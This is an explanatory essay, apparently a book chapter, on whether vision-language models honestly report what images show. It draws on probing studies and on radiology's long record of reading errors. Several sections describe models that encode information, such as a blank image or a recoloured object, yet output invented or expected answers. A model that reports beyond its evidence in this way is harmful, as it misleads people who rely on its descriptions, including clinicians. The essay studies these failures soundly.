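# Honest reporting of what a vision-language model perceives

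## How models and radiologists turn an image into a report

A vision-language model (VLM) is a program that takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can give it a holiday photograph and ask what is in it, or a chest X-ray and ask for a written report. Either answer is a report of what the image shows, and people who cannot see the image, or have no time to look, will rely on it. The report can name things that are not there or leave out things that are. It can also describe an image that nobody supplied, a failure known as a mirage. The tone is equally confident in all these cases, so an honest report must be accurate and also let readers tell what came from the image and what the program filled in.

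Radiologists also turn images into text, and they have counted their own mistakes since the late 1940s. Their record is a standard for judging the tests and remedies that researchers now propose for VLMs.

### From pixels to words

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on vision-language models (VLMs), splits a typical VLM into a vision encoder, a language model and some mechanism that joins them.

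The encoder works on small squares of the image called patches. In most of the downloadable models described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), a patch is 16 pixels on a side. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch amounts to 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The encoder multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length), adds a signal for the patch's position, and runs all the vectors through a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. In each transformer layer, an operation called attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of the others, with weights computed by comparing the vectors with one another. After enough layers, the vector for a patch of brown fur also carries information about the ear above it.

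These vectors are still in the wrong format for a language model, which works on tokens: words or pieces of words, each with its own vector. A small network, the projector, converts the encoder's output into vectors of the same length, and these are the image tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on another downloadable family, describes a two-layer projector that merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one token. As *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) points out, one token then stands for a square of 32 × 32 pixels, so a photograph of 1,024 by 768 pixels becomes 32 × 24 = 768 tokens. Gemma 4 instead caps the number per image, at one of five settings from 70 to 1,120. Whatever detail fails to make it into these vectors is out of the language model's reach. (All this comes from open models. Google has not disclosed the architecture of Gemini, its main commercial model.)

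The language model receives one long sequence, usually the image tokens and then the user's question. It computes a score, called a logit, for how well each entry in its vocabulary (262,000 entries in Gemma 4) would serve as the next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of entry k is exp(uₖ) divided by the sum of exp(uⱼ) over all entries j, where uₖ is the logit of entry k. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

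The program then picks a word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same input gives the same output, but longer texts become bland and repetitive. Sampling draws a word at random in proportion to the probabilities. Most systems sample, and they divide the logits by a number τ, called the temperature, before the softmax. In the toy example, τ = 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and τ = 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy, while τ = 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. The program appends the chosen word to the sequence, computes new scores, and repeats until it produces an end marker. The probability of an answer t₁ … tₙ, given image tokens v and question q, is the product of the terms p(tᵢ | v, q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

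Much of how VLMs mislead is already visible in that product. Each word depends on the question and the words already written as well as on the image. The model can still compute the product when v is blank or missing, and unless training has taught it to remark on the absence, it will produce a fluent answer. The printed text also omits each word's probability, so a reader can't distinguish an "all" with probability 0.44 from one with probability 0.95.

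Some recent designs have no separate encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 feeds patches of 48 × 48 pixels into the language model through a single learned matrix. Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, investigated where such a model processes the image. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to identify which of 31 things a picture showed. The probe was right 8.4% of the time at the model's input and 95.5% of the time by layer 21. In Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, the figure was 94.2% at the input. They then asked the Gemma model whether the thing in the picture was alive, while adding noise to the image positions at one layer at a time. Noise at any layer up to about the 23rd ruined the answers. Noise at later layers did no harm, presumably because the text positions had already taken in the image information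 needed to answer. The early layers do the encoder's job, so the step-by-step account above still describes the process even where the parts have merged.

Medical systems use the same design. *CWCD* (2026), a method for generating structured medical reports, builds on an image encoder, a projector and a language model that outputs one token at a time.

### When the answer comes from expectation

A VLM's language model typically learns from a very large amount of text before developers connect it to images. Training raises the probability it assigns to the actual next word in billions of sentences, and in the process it learns many facts, such as that chickens have two legs. Its language prior is what it would predict from text alone, without the image. This prior usually helps, because most chickens in photographs do have two legs.

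*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of early 2025 on altered pictures of familiar things, such as birds with an extra leg and an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models made no mistakes on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they averaged 17% accuracy overall and about 1% on birds with an added leg. Three quarters of their answers about the altered pictures would have been correct for the ordinary version.

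Newer models do better, but the pattern persists. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of the errors gave the usual count. A model that was just bad at counting would have spread its errors over several numbers. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, based on the majority vote of 25 annotators per picture, so one person would probably do a little worse. The models ran with their reasoning modes off, and 14 of the 16 were downloadable models of modest size. Larger models did better in most families, but turning reasoning on in four models added only 3.8 points. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones.

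These models do use the picture. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the animal's name in the question with a vague word ("animal" for "parrot"), accuracy hardly changed, so recognizing the animal in the image, rather than reading its name, seems to trigger the usual answer. The model sees enough to identify a chicken, then answers "two" because that is the normal number for chickens. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, a small gain but in the direction this explanation predicts. The experiment can't show how much of the expectation comes from text and how much from the thousands of ordinary chickens in the training pictures.

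Grounding is the degree to which an answer depends on the image supplied. Asking how many legs an ordinary chicken has in a photo can't show whether a model's answer is grounded, because "two" is correct whether or not the model used the image.

### Inventing and leaving out

The prior can lead a model to count a part that isn't there, such as by answering "four" for a dog with three legs, or to leave out one that is, such as by answering "two" for a chicken with three. The first error was much more common in *CounterCount*, where models gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with a part removed and 22–36% of those with a part added.

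Object hallucination means asserting that a supplied image contains an object when it does not. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied it in programs that wrote one-sentence captions. One program described a woman on the phone as sitting on a bench, though the image showed no bench. Another described a plate of broccoli as having a fork beside it. To find out where the fork came from, the researchers trained one network to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The image network predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the word network's top prediction was "fork". The captioning programs that hallucinated more also tended to make errors like those of a text-only predictor. Reliance on likely wording still helps explain hallucination in today's VLMs,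 which are far more capable than those programs.

Omission is harder to identify than hallucination. It means leaving out something visible that the report should have contained, so identifying it requires some agreement about what the report should cover, whereas a hallucination can be identified by checking the report against the image. Rohrbach and colleagues accept that missing a prominent object is a failure, but they don't pursue the matter because a caption is a summary and nobody expects it to list everything. They also cite research on visually impaired users of automatic captions, some of whom cared more about coverage and others more about correctness. A caption can acceptably leave out a lamp in the corner, but radiologists call it a miss when a chest X-ray report leaves out a tumour.

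### What radiology has counted

That shared understanding of what a report should tell its reader is one reason to look to radiology. Another is that a biopsy, an operation or the course of the illness often settles later what an image showed. Hospitals keep the images, so researchers can reread them. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) lists studies that did this. In one, researchers reread the earlier chest films of patients later diagnosed with lung cancer and found that the original readers had missed a visible lesion in 40% of cases. VLM researchers rarely have such independent evidence. Their reference standard, the record of what is in the image, is usually a set of labels that someone made by looking at the same image.

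Radiology's own standard is far from perfect. When radiologists re-read old mammograms of women who were later found to have breast cancer, they found signs of it in 41% if they did not know the outcome and in 75% if they did. Often there is no later proof, and the standard is the opinion of other radiologists. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* (Burti, Zotti and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on the history of human radiology, therefore stresses the difference between a discrepancy, where two readings differ, and an error, where a reading is wrong by an independent standard. Two readers can agree and both be wrong. Radiologists can also disagree with their own earlier readings. Brady describes three experienced radiologists who re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic scans and differed in some major way from their own earlier reports 32% of the time.

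Counts of radiologists' errors go back to the radiologist L. H. Garland, whose best-known paper is *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (1949). Garland showed that experienced, competent readers often overlooked visible disease. Most people had previously blamed diagnostic disagreements on ignorance, carelessness or poor films. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) gives an error rate of 33% on films that contained an abnormality, judged against the consensus of a group of experts, and about 4% in ordinary practice, where normal and abnormal studies are mixed. With about a billion examinations a year worldwide, even the lower rate means 40 million errors.

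These two numbers are shares of different things. Garland's is a share of abnormal films only, while the lower one is a share of all the films in a day's work, including normal ones, which cannot add to the misses. If one film in eight is abnormal and the reader misses a third of those, the misses come to about 4% of all films. The difference in denominators cannot be the whole explanation, since in a clinic where half the studies are abnormal, the same miss rate would produce 17%, before counting any false alarms. The veteran radiologist Leonard Berlin, in Radiology Business' *Q&A with Leonard Berlin, MD*, calls the higher number "a research figure". It is probably higher partly because research cases are often harder and investigators look for misses that nobody would notice in daily work. Still, the lower figure has some independent support. Brady cites a study of emergency X-rays in which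 two readers had major disagreements on 5–9% of cases, from which its author estimated that each reader was wrong on 3–6%.

A model's overall error rate on a VLM benchmark also changes with the proportion of questions about things that are in the picture, even if the model stays the same.

Radiologists often say that their error rate has not changed in seventy years. In *Human Error In Radiology*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Michael Bruno of Penn State University takes this as a sign of a human factor that better machines and better knowledge do not affect. He may be right, but reported error rates vary so widely that it is hard to tell a flat trend from a slowly falling one. Waite and colleagues report rates from 13% to 90% in academic settings, depending on the conditions and the definition of error.

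### Where the comparison is weak

Radiologists notice when the screen is blank or shows the wrong patient's image, and they call someone. A VLM has no separate step to check for an image before it starts to write. Researchers who study radiologists' errors take the presence of an image for granted, so their work is of little help in explaining why a VLM reports on an image it was not given.

Radiologists search an image by moving their eyes from place to place. Eye-tracking shows that experts look at an abnormality sooner than novices do, with fewer stops, and it can show whether a radiologist looked at a lesion that the report left out. A VLM processes all its image tokens together in a single pass. Researchers can inspect its attention weights, but these are not equivalent to eye movements, so explanations of human misses based on where people look may not apply to VLMs.

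Models and radiologists both use expectation. A radiologist reads the referral note and knows which diseases are likely at the patient's age. In a study that Brady cites, five experienced radiologists were right on 77% of plain films without clinical information and on 80% with it. Nobody considers that improvement dishonest, so using a prior is legitimate as long as the report does not present something that was merely likely as visible on the film.

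The last difference is that radiologists are accountable for their reports, which become a permanent part of the patient's record and can lead to lawsuits. Waite and colleagues cite an analysis of 496 malpractice suits in which failure to diagnose was the issue in 78% of cases. Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court to the effect that a careful radiologist can miss an abnormality without being negligent. Many departments have also moved from blame towards what Burti and colleagues describe as "just culture", which reserves sanctions for recklessness and treats ordinary slips as something to learn from. Both malpractice law and just culture rely on a person who remembers the case and wants to avoid repeating it. A VLM has no such stake in its last report, so any pressure to report honestly has to come from the people who train and deploy it.

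## The difference between what a model encodes and what it says

The people who train and deploy VLMs need a definition of honesty that they can test. Researchers can compare a model's report with the information the model took from the image, so a report can be defined as honest if it states what that information supports, with no more confidence than the information warrants, and indicates when there is no information to support an answer. Intent to deceive, the usual mark of a lie, can't be part of the definition because nobody knows how to check a VLM for it.

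### Four properties of a report

Honesty is different from accuracy, grounding and calibration, though they are easily confused. A report is accurate if it matches the world, grounded if it depends on the image supplied, and calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often such reports are right. Suppose that 95% of the bananas in a set of photographs are yellow, and a program answers "yellow, 95% sure" every time without opening the files. Its answers are right 95% of the time and perfectly calibrated, but they aren't grounded, because they don't depend on the photographs. They also aren't honest as descriptions of the photographs, because they present a fact about bananas in general as an observation.

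A grounded report can also be wrong. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a predecessor of Qwen3-VL, whether one object was in front of or behind another. The model scored 31% with the picture and 45% with a plain grey rectangle in its place, where guessing would give 50%, so it was using the picture but usually getting the direction backwards.

An honest answer can be inaccurate when the image is misleading. For example, a yellow banana photographed under green light has green pixels. A model that encodes green and answers "green" is honest but wrong about the banana. If it answers "yellow" because bananas usually are, it is right, but the reader doesn't learn that the banana looked green in the picture. Answering "It looks green, perhaps because of the lighting" would be both accurate and honest.

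### Encoded or not, reported or not

A model encodes a fact when its activations carry information about it. If a model is shown a picture of a banana recoloured blue and encodes the blue but answers "yellow", it has made a reporting error. Radiologists make a similar error when they look at a lesion but do not report it.

The model may also fail to encode the colour, perhaps because the banana is tiny. It can still answer "blue" if the question mentions a blue banana. An accuracy score counts that guess as correct, even though the guess is not an honest report of the image. If the model answers "yellow" instead, it has filled in the missing colour with the one it expects. An honest answer would have been "I can't make out the colour."

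A model may call a blue object "yellow" because it never encoded the blue, or because it encoded the blue but didn't report it. An accuracy score counts both as the same error, but the first calls for a better encoder or a sharper image, and the second for a change in how the model turns its activations into words.

A model can also encode the absence of a picture. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) gave nine downloadable VLMs black images along with ordinary questions. Probes on the models' activations could tell black images from real ones at least 99% of the time. Yet in 28.1% of 9,000 trials the model made up an answer, even though the black image had made statements such as "the image is black" more probable and had shifted the probabilities of the model's next words. Hong and Quan suggest calling this "visual akrasia", after the Greek word for acting against one's better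 judgement. Models varied widely, with the Qwen3-VL models declining to answer in 93–98% of trials and Pixtral-12B answering in 72%.

### The argument that models see more than they report

Many researchers now think that false reports often come from the reporting stage. Their argument has three premises:

1. When a model gives a false report, its activations often carry the information needed for a true one.
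2. That information comes from the image, not from the question or from what is usually the case.
3. The layers that choose the words could have used it.

If all three hold, many false reports are failures of reporting, and a better encoder would not prevent them. Training for honesty could help, since the model would already encode the correct information.

### Three ways to examine activations

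The simplest probe is a logistic regression. It takes a vector of activations h, multiplies each number by a learned weight in w, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as activations from images of blue and yellow bananas, and test it on new ones. They often score it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

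The logit lens needs no training. It puts an earlier layer's vector through the final normalization and the matrix that produces the logits, which normally process only the last layer's vector. The result shows which word the model would output if it stopped at that earlier layer. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed an image token from a picture of a star through Gemma3-12B. Up to about layer 30, the lens gave unrelated words such as "and". Around layers 31 to 33 it gave approximations such as "pointed", and by layer 34 it gave "star". Because the matrix was trained only on the last layer's vectors, the lens can miss information that earlier layers hold in another form.

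Probes and the lens show what activations contain, but activation patching is needed to test whether they affect the model's answer. The researcher runs the model on a picture of a blue banana and on one of a yellow banana, copies some of the activations from the yellow run into the blue run at a chosen layer, and lets the blue run continue. If the answer changes from "blue" to "yellow", the copied activations affect the answer.

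### Blue bananas

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) applies probes and the logit lens to ten VLMs with up to 72 billion parameters, and activation patching to nine of them. Its main test set has 493 pictures of everyday things in the wrong colour, including the blue banana. A model succeeds on a picture if its final logit is higher for the pictured colour than for the usual one. Success rates ranged from 58% to 96% across the models.

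The failures did not look like blindness. A tenth of the way through the layers, probes for the colour already had an AUC above 0.86 in every model, and by halfway it was above 0.99. The probes were almost equally confident on pictures that the model went on to get right and wrong. The researchers also measured how far a model's activations for the recoloured object were from its activations for the normal one. Averaged over successes, this distance was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average over failures, with no consistent direction. (They concede that the distance measures any difference between two pictures, and that probes trained on specific attributes would be a more targeted test.)

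Across the seven smaller models, the success rate had a rank correlation of 0.847 with the final gap between the two logits, but only 0.198 with the strength of the encoding. The first correlation is unsurprising, because a success is by definition a picture where the final gap favours the visible colour, so a model with a larger average gap will almost inevitably have more successes. The second is based on only seven models, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Better evidence that encoding strength barely predicts success comes from 3,451 individual trials, where it had an AUC of 0.528, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

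In the patching experiment, the researchers copied activations from a run on the normal picture into a run on the recoloured one. Copying them only at the last position, the standard method for text models, changed the answer from the visible colour to the usual one in 0–1% of trials. Copying them at every position changed it in 60–84%, and nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens. Correct answers therefore depend on colour information spread over many image tokens. But replacing every activation at one layer is close to swapping the picture itself, and a model that sees a yellow banana should answer "yellow". The experiment turned right answers into wrong ones, so it did not show that the information in a failed run could have produced a right answer. When the researchers adjusted activations to push failed runs towards the visible colour, accuracy rose by at most 3.8 points.

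An image can overrule what a model knows, so the account of a strong prior overruling weak sight also needs correcting. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used pictures from the same collection but asked five models two different questions. When asked what colour the strawberry in the picture was, the models were right at least 86% of the time. When asked what colour a strawberry usually is, they often gave the colour in the picture, and accuracy fell from above 91% with an ordinary strawberry to between 18% and 56% with a recoloured one.

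Lietzow and colleagues traced the "usual" answers to a few attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within each layer. When they set the output of 2.5–4.8% of the heads to zero, 68–96% of the answers about the usual colour switched to the colour in the picture. At most 7.5% of the answers about the visible colour changed. The visible colour thus seems to be the default answer, and the model seems to need these heads to give the usual colour. The same heads may be active when a model wrongly calls a blue banana yellow, but the study covered only pictures on which the model had answered both questions correctly. The result also does not carry over to everything in a picture, since models in the counting experiments with extra legs and stripes gave the usual number most of the time.

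### How many errors fit the pattern

Recoloured bananas are rare outside laboratories, but *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often the first premise holds for ordinary errors. Two 7-billion-parameter models answered questions about the colour, material and shape of things in some 6,000 natural photographs. The probe applies the logit lens to the image tokens that cover the object and checks at each layer whether the right word ("red") ranks above its rivals ("green", "blue"). In these models the image comes before the question, and each token draws only on earlier ones, so the wording of the question cannot affect the image tokens.

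The probe found the evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. A probe can find evidence that isn't there, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors with the evidence encoded, and s the chance that the probe finds nothing when nothing is there. The probe then finds nothing in at least s(1 − μ) of all errors. For LLaVA that share was 15.6%, so 1 − μ is at most 0.156/s. To estimate s, they added noise to the object and counted how often the probe then found nothing, which works out to about 69% of the time for LLaVA. So 1 − μ is at most 22.5%, and μ is at least 77.5%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

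Moderate noise leaves some evidence in place, so the true s should be higher than the estimate, which makes the bound cautious. But noise hides more than colour. If the probe guesses "red" because it recognizes the outline of a fire engine, noise removes the outline too, and the estimate of s comes out too high. Even so, the bounds are far from the point where failures of sight would become the majority. In a further test, forcing the models to pay more attention to the object in question corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others, so the probe was detecting something that mattered, although most errors remained.

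### Does the information come from the image?

A probe with many weights can succeed by memorizing its training examples or by using clues unrelated to the picture. The standard precaution is to run a control task, which means training the same probe on meaningless labels to see how well it does. When Liao and colleagues shuffled the labels on questions about whether one object was above or below another, their probe still scored 63%. It scored 94% with the real labels, so memorization alone doesn't explain its success.

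The model itself answered only 59% of these questions correctly. Amplifying the activations in the direction that the probe had found raised this to 79%, with no training, but it did so by strengthening a tendency to answer "above", not by drawing on hidden knowledge of up and down. When the researchers replaced the picture with a grey rectangle, the model scored 60%, and amplification still added 19 points, compared with 21 with the picture, so the answers did not depend on the picture. In all fourteen models that Liao and colleagues studied, the broad pattern was that left-right answers depended on the image and up-down answers did not.

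They conclude that the probe was also reading this habit. Testing only the model's answers on a grey rectangle can't establish this, because the activations might hold image information that the model doesn't use in its answers. Establishing it also requires running the probe on blank images.

The logit lens can mislead in a similar way. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Genpei Zhang (2026) applied it to errors that three VLMs made on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. The right answer ranked first at some middle layer in 68–91% of the errors. But the middle layers favoured "yes" in 95–100% of cases when the model wrongly answered "no", and favoured "no" in fewer than 5% of cases when it wrongly answered "yes". Middle layers that favoured "yes" whatever the picture showed would produce the same pattern, so the 68–91% is poor evidence that these models encoded the right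 answer.

### Could the answer have used it?

Shahgir and colleagues used tasks in which language helps little. Each question showed a reference shape in one image and four candidates in another, and the model had to pick the match. Some shapes were familiar, such as stars and circles, and others were random closed curves that the researchers call squiggles. Qwen3-VL-2B matched 29.0% of squiggles, barely above chance. When the researchers instead picked the candidate whose activations in the model were most similar to the reference's, they matched 74.2%.

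The researchers attribute the gap to missing names. With a star, the model can solve the problem in words by noting that the reference and option C are both stars. In photographs, five of six models showed a wider gap between activations and answers for nameless points, such as a joint between two tubes of a bicycle, than for named ones, such as a pedal. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step about squiggles lowered its accuracy from 57.1% to 37.7%, because it described them in made-up detail. When the researchers taught the 2-billion-parameter model to call each squiggle by an ordinary noun such as "anchor", its matching accuracy rose from 29.0% to 86.0%. Using random six-character strings as names instead raised it to 62.8%.

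In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhaoning Zhang (2026) objects that the comparison of activations had an unfair advantage. The researchers supplied the locations of the reference and the candidates for the comparison, while the model had to find them itself. The right candidate was also an exact copy of the reference, so finding that their activations matched mostly confirmed that their pixels matched.

Zhang's own probe therefore read only the position from which the model produces its answer. On squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% correctly and the probe 64%. With both images grey, the probe fell to 31.5% or less, where guessing gives 25%, so its accuracy depended on the images. The model might simply have had the answer but favoured certain letters, so Zhang fitted a correction to the scores of the four letters to remove any such bias. The probe was still 21.3 points more accurate. For nameable shapes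 the gap was almost as large, at 19.0 points. This suggests that names help the model to answer, but that their absence does not explain why it leaves information unused.

The result also counts against the plain form of the third premise. Zhang removed the signal that the probe had read, and in other runs doubled or quadrupled its strength, but accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The right match was present where the model writes its answer, yet the answer did not depend on it.

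The model failed in another way when matching the same part on two different objects, such as two bicycles. The probe at the answer position did no better than the model, at about 43%. Comparing activations at the marked places in the two images did 16 points better, so the information was in the image tokens but never reached the answer position. Retraining 32 attention heads, 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2%. Retraining 32 randomly chosen heads in the same layers gave 67.7%, so the choice of heads mattered less than the training itself. Shahgir and colleagues got a similar result by training directly on squiggle matching. After 1,000 examples, the small Qwen model matched 98.7% of new squiggles and did nearly as well on simple mazes, which it had never trained on.

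So "could have used it" is true if it means that modest retraining would let the model use the information, but it is often false of the model as it stands. Genpei Zhang's patching experiments on yes-or-no questions seem to support the second claim, since copying activations from another question at a single position corrected 0 of 50, 0 of 44 and 1 of 50 errors in three models. But this is weak evidence, because Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that patching a single position does almost nothing even where patching all positions changes most answers.

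In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Genpei Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each picture that the question was about and measured the change in next-token probabilities using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all tokens, where p and q are the probabilities before and after blurring, and it is zero if nothing changes. Across six models and three benchmarks, the divergence stayed below 0.05 for 40% to 97% of samples. Zhang then took 83 samples with such low divergence and trained probes on each model's vision encoder to tell blurred pictures from clear ones. The probes were right 72–79% of the time, while the models' answers changed on only 2–11% of the samples.

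The contrast is partly a product of the design. Zhang chose those 83 samples because one model's output hardly changed on them, so a low rate of changed answers was likely. The probes detected the blur, not the answer to the question, and a model that can still recognize a blurred dog should keep answering "dog". The more informative result is that the models tended to be insensitive on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models. This suggests that some questions tend to get answers that ignore the picture, regardless of the model.

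### When the language model cannot read the encoder

Information may also go unused because it is in a form that the language model never learned to interpret. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, built VLMs by connecting a vision encoder and a language model that had each already learned certain concepts, such as pizzas and umbrellas. They removed those concepts from the paired images and texts used to connect the two. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model named the missing concepts in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% for a model trained on the full data. It described a pizza as a round pie with a crust, and an umbrella as "a colorful kite".

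A probe on the encoder would have found the umbrella, because a probe learns from labelled examples how to map the encoder's features to "umbrella". The VLM had not learned such a mapping, so its language model could not identify the umbrella from those features. Calling this a failure of reporting would therefore be misleading.

Gideoni and colleagues argue that the mismatch comes from the data and will persist at any scale. Two street scenes with red buses or old buildings can look nearly identical to a vision model while their captions have little in common. They also trained 37 VLMs that differed only in the encoder. The VLMs whose encoders organized concepts more as the language model does scored higher on benchmarks of known VLM failures, including counting the legs of altered animals, but not on two tests of reasoning. As they acknowledge, this is a correlation, and they have not shown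 that repairing the mismatch removes the failures. The retraining results for squiggles and bicycle parts suggest that particular gaps are easy to close, even if the two kinds of representation never match in general.

### What "perceives" can mean

To say that a VLM "perceives" the blue of a banana can have a testable meaning that implies nothing about experience. That meaning must require more than the information being somewhere in the system, because an image file also contains the colour of every pixel and does not perceive anything. But it should not require that the model's answer depend on the information. A model that ignores what it encodes would then count as not perceiving it, which would make a failure of reporting impossible by definition.

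A workable compromise is to count information as perceived if a simple probe can decode it at the position where the model writes its answer, as long as the probe fails when the image is blank. This standard also defines "the evidence the model has" in the definition of an honest report. Under this standard, Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers about squiggles are dishonest whenever the probe decodes the right match. If a model calls an umbrella a kite, it has made an honest mistake unless a probe at that position decodes the umbrella.

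## Classifying reading errors: missed, misjudged and invented findings

Long before anyone trained a probe on a VLM, radiologists were tracking readers' eye movements to investigate whether a reader had taken in something the report left out. If a radiologist's eyes rest on a tumour for two seconds and the report doesn't mention it, the miss probably has a different cause than if the eyes never went near the tumour, and it may need a different remedy.

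### What gaze shows about a miss

In their classic 1978 study, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded readers' eye movements as they searched chest films for lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers. They then sorted the missed nodules by how long the reader had looked at them. About 30% of the misses were search errors, in which the reader's eyes never landed on the nodule. About 25% were recognition errors, in which the eyes landed on it too briefly for the reader to take in its features. About 45% were decision errors, in which the reader looked long enough but dismissed the nodule.

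Researchers distinguish recognition errors from decision errors only by how long the reader looked at the missed finding. Waite and colleagues put the usual cut-off at 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the type of scan. Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, used one second and found an even larger share of decision errors. Seven experienced radiologists looked for 81 nodules in 120 digital chest images and missed 27% of them. The researchers tracked the eyes of four of the radiologists on 45 of the images. These readers had looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average, and for more than a second in 65% of the misses.

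The missed nodules were also about as conspicuous as the detected ones, on an index that combined size, contrast and edge sharpness. Manning and colleagues therefore doubt that sharper images will always improve diagnosis. They concede that the index may be flawed, since it barely predicted which nodules the readers would report.

Using one cut-off for every abnormality is hard to defend because, as Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) point out in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others. If a reader recognizes an obvious fracture in 0.4 seconds but dismisses it as an old injury, the cut-off classifies this as a recognition error. If another reader stares at a faint nodule behind a rib for two seconds without ever making it out, the cut-off classifies that as a decision error.

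Another way to tell whether radiologists consciously considered an abnormality is to have them talk while they read. Adamo and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists explained aloud how they were searching chest films. By this measure, fewer of the misses were decision errors than the gaze times had suggested. But on films with more than one abnormality, the radiologists missed less when talking than when reading in silence, so talking had changed how they read.

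Gaze times are still informative. In Manning and colleagues' study, radiologists made 80% of their correct "nothing here" decisions within a second, but they looked at most of the nodules they missed for more than a second. Something about those nodules had usually held their attention, even if they never recognized what it was.

A VLM can't make a search error, because it processes all its image tokens together. It can fail to encode a nodule, which resembles a recognition error, or encode it but leave it out of the report, which resembles a decision error. Researchers can use probes to tell these two failures apart, roughly as they use eye-tracking to classify radiologists' errors.

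### Errors in everyday practice

Hospitals don't track their radiologists' eyes, so they classify errors from the report and from what later emerged about the patient. In the usual division, given by Brady, 60–80% of errors are perceptual, meaning the radiologist misses an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. The other 20–40% are cognitive or interpretive, meaning the radiologist identifies the abnormality but misunderstands what it means.

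This seems to contradict the gaze studies, where many misses were errors of decision, because researchers without eye-tracking call every miss perceptual, as Waite and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that 70% of all errors are misses and that 45% of those are decision errors, as in the 1978 study. Then about 32% of all errors (0.70 × 0.45) should move from the perceptual group to the interpretive one, which would grow from 30% to just over 60%. The results for lung nodules may not hold for other scans, but the common claim that most radiological errors are perceptual depends heavily on counting every miss as perceptual.

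Finer classifications come from conferences where departments review their problem cases. Renfrew and colleagues (1992) classified 182 cases from a US teaching hospital. According to Brady, the two most common categories were under-reading, where the radiologist missed the abnormality, and faulty reasoning. Faulty reasoning included misinterpretation, too short a list of possible diagnoses, and over-reading (reporting an abnormality that isn't there). Complacency, lack of knowledge and poor communication accounted for fewer cases.

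Kim and Mansfield (2014) extended this scheme using 1,269 errors from eight years of conferences at a US army medical centre. Brady lists eight of their categories, which cover about 93% of the errors.

| Type of error | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reading | The radiologist did not report a visible abnormality | 42% |
| Satisfaction of search | The radiologist found one abnormality and missed another | 22% |
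| Faulty reasoning | The radiologist saw the abnormality but gave the wrong cause | 9% |
| Outside the area of interest | The abnormality was visible at the edge of the scan or away from the part under examination | 7% |
| Satisfaction of report | The radiologist relied on an earlier report and repeated its error | 6% |
| Earlier scans not consulted | The radiologist did not look at previous images | 5% |
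| Clinical history | The information about the patient was wrong or incomplete | 2% |
| Communication | A correct report did not reach the patient's doctor | 0.08% |

The last category is a single case. Waite and colleagues count every other category except faulty reasoning as missed diagnoses, which makes 84% of the errors misses, more than the usual 60–80%. How the cases were chosen probably explains much of the excess. Waite and colleagues describe them as 656 examinations in which an error had delayed a diagnosis. A missed tumour delays a diagnosis, but an invented one usually leads to further tests that find nothing, so a collection of delayed diagnoses will contain few invented findings however often radiologists report them.

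### When one finding hides another

The term "satisfaction of search" implies a reason why a radiologist missed a second abnormality. Brady shows a CT scan on which the radiologist reported cancer that had spread to the lungs and lymph nodes but missed a further deposit in the pancreas. We can't tell from the report alone whether the radiologist missed it because the other findings seemed to settle the matter or would have missed it anyway.

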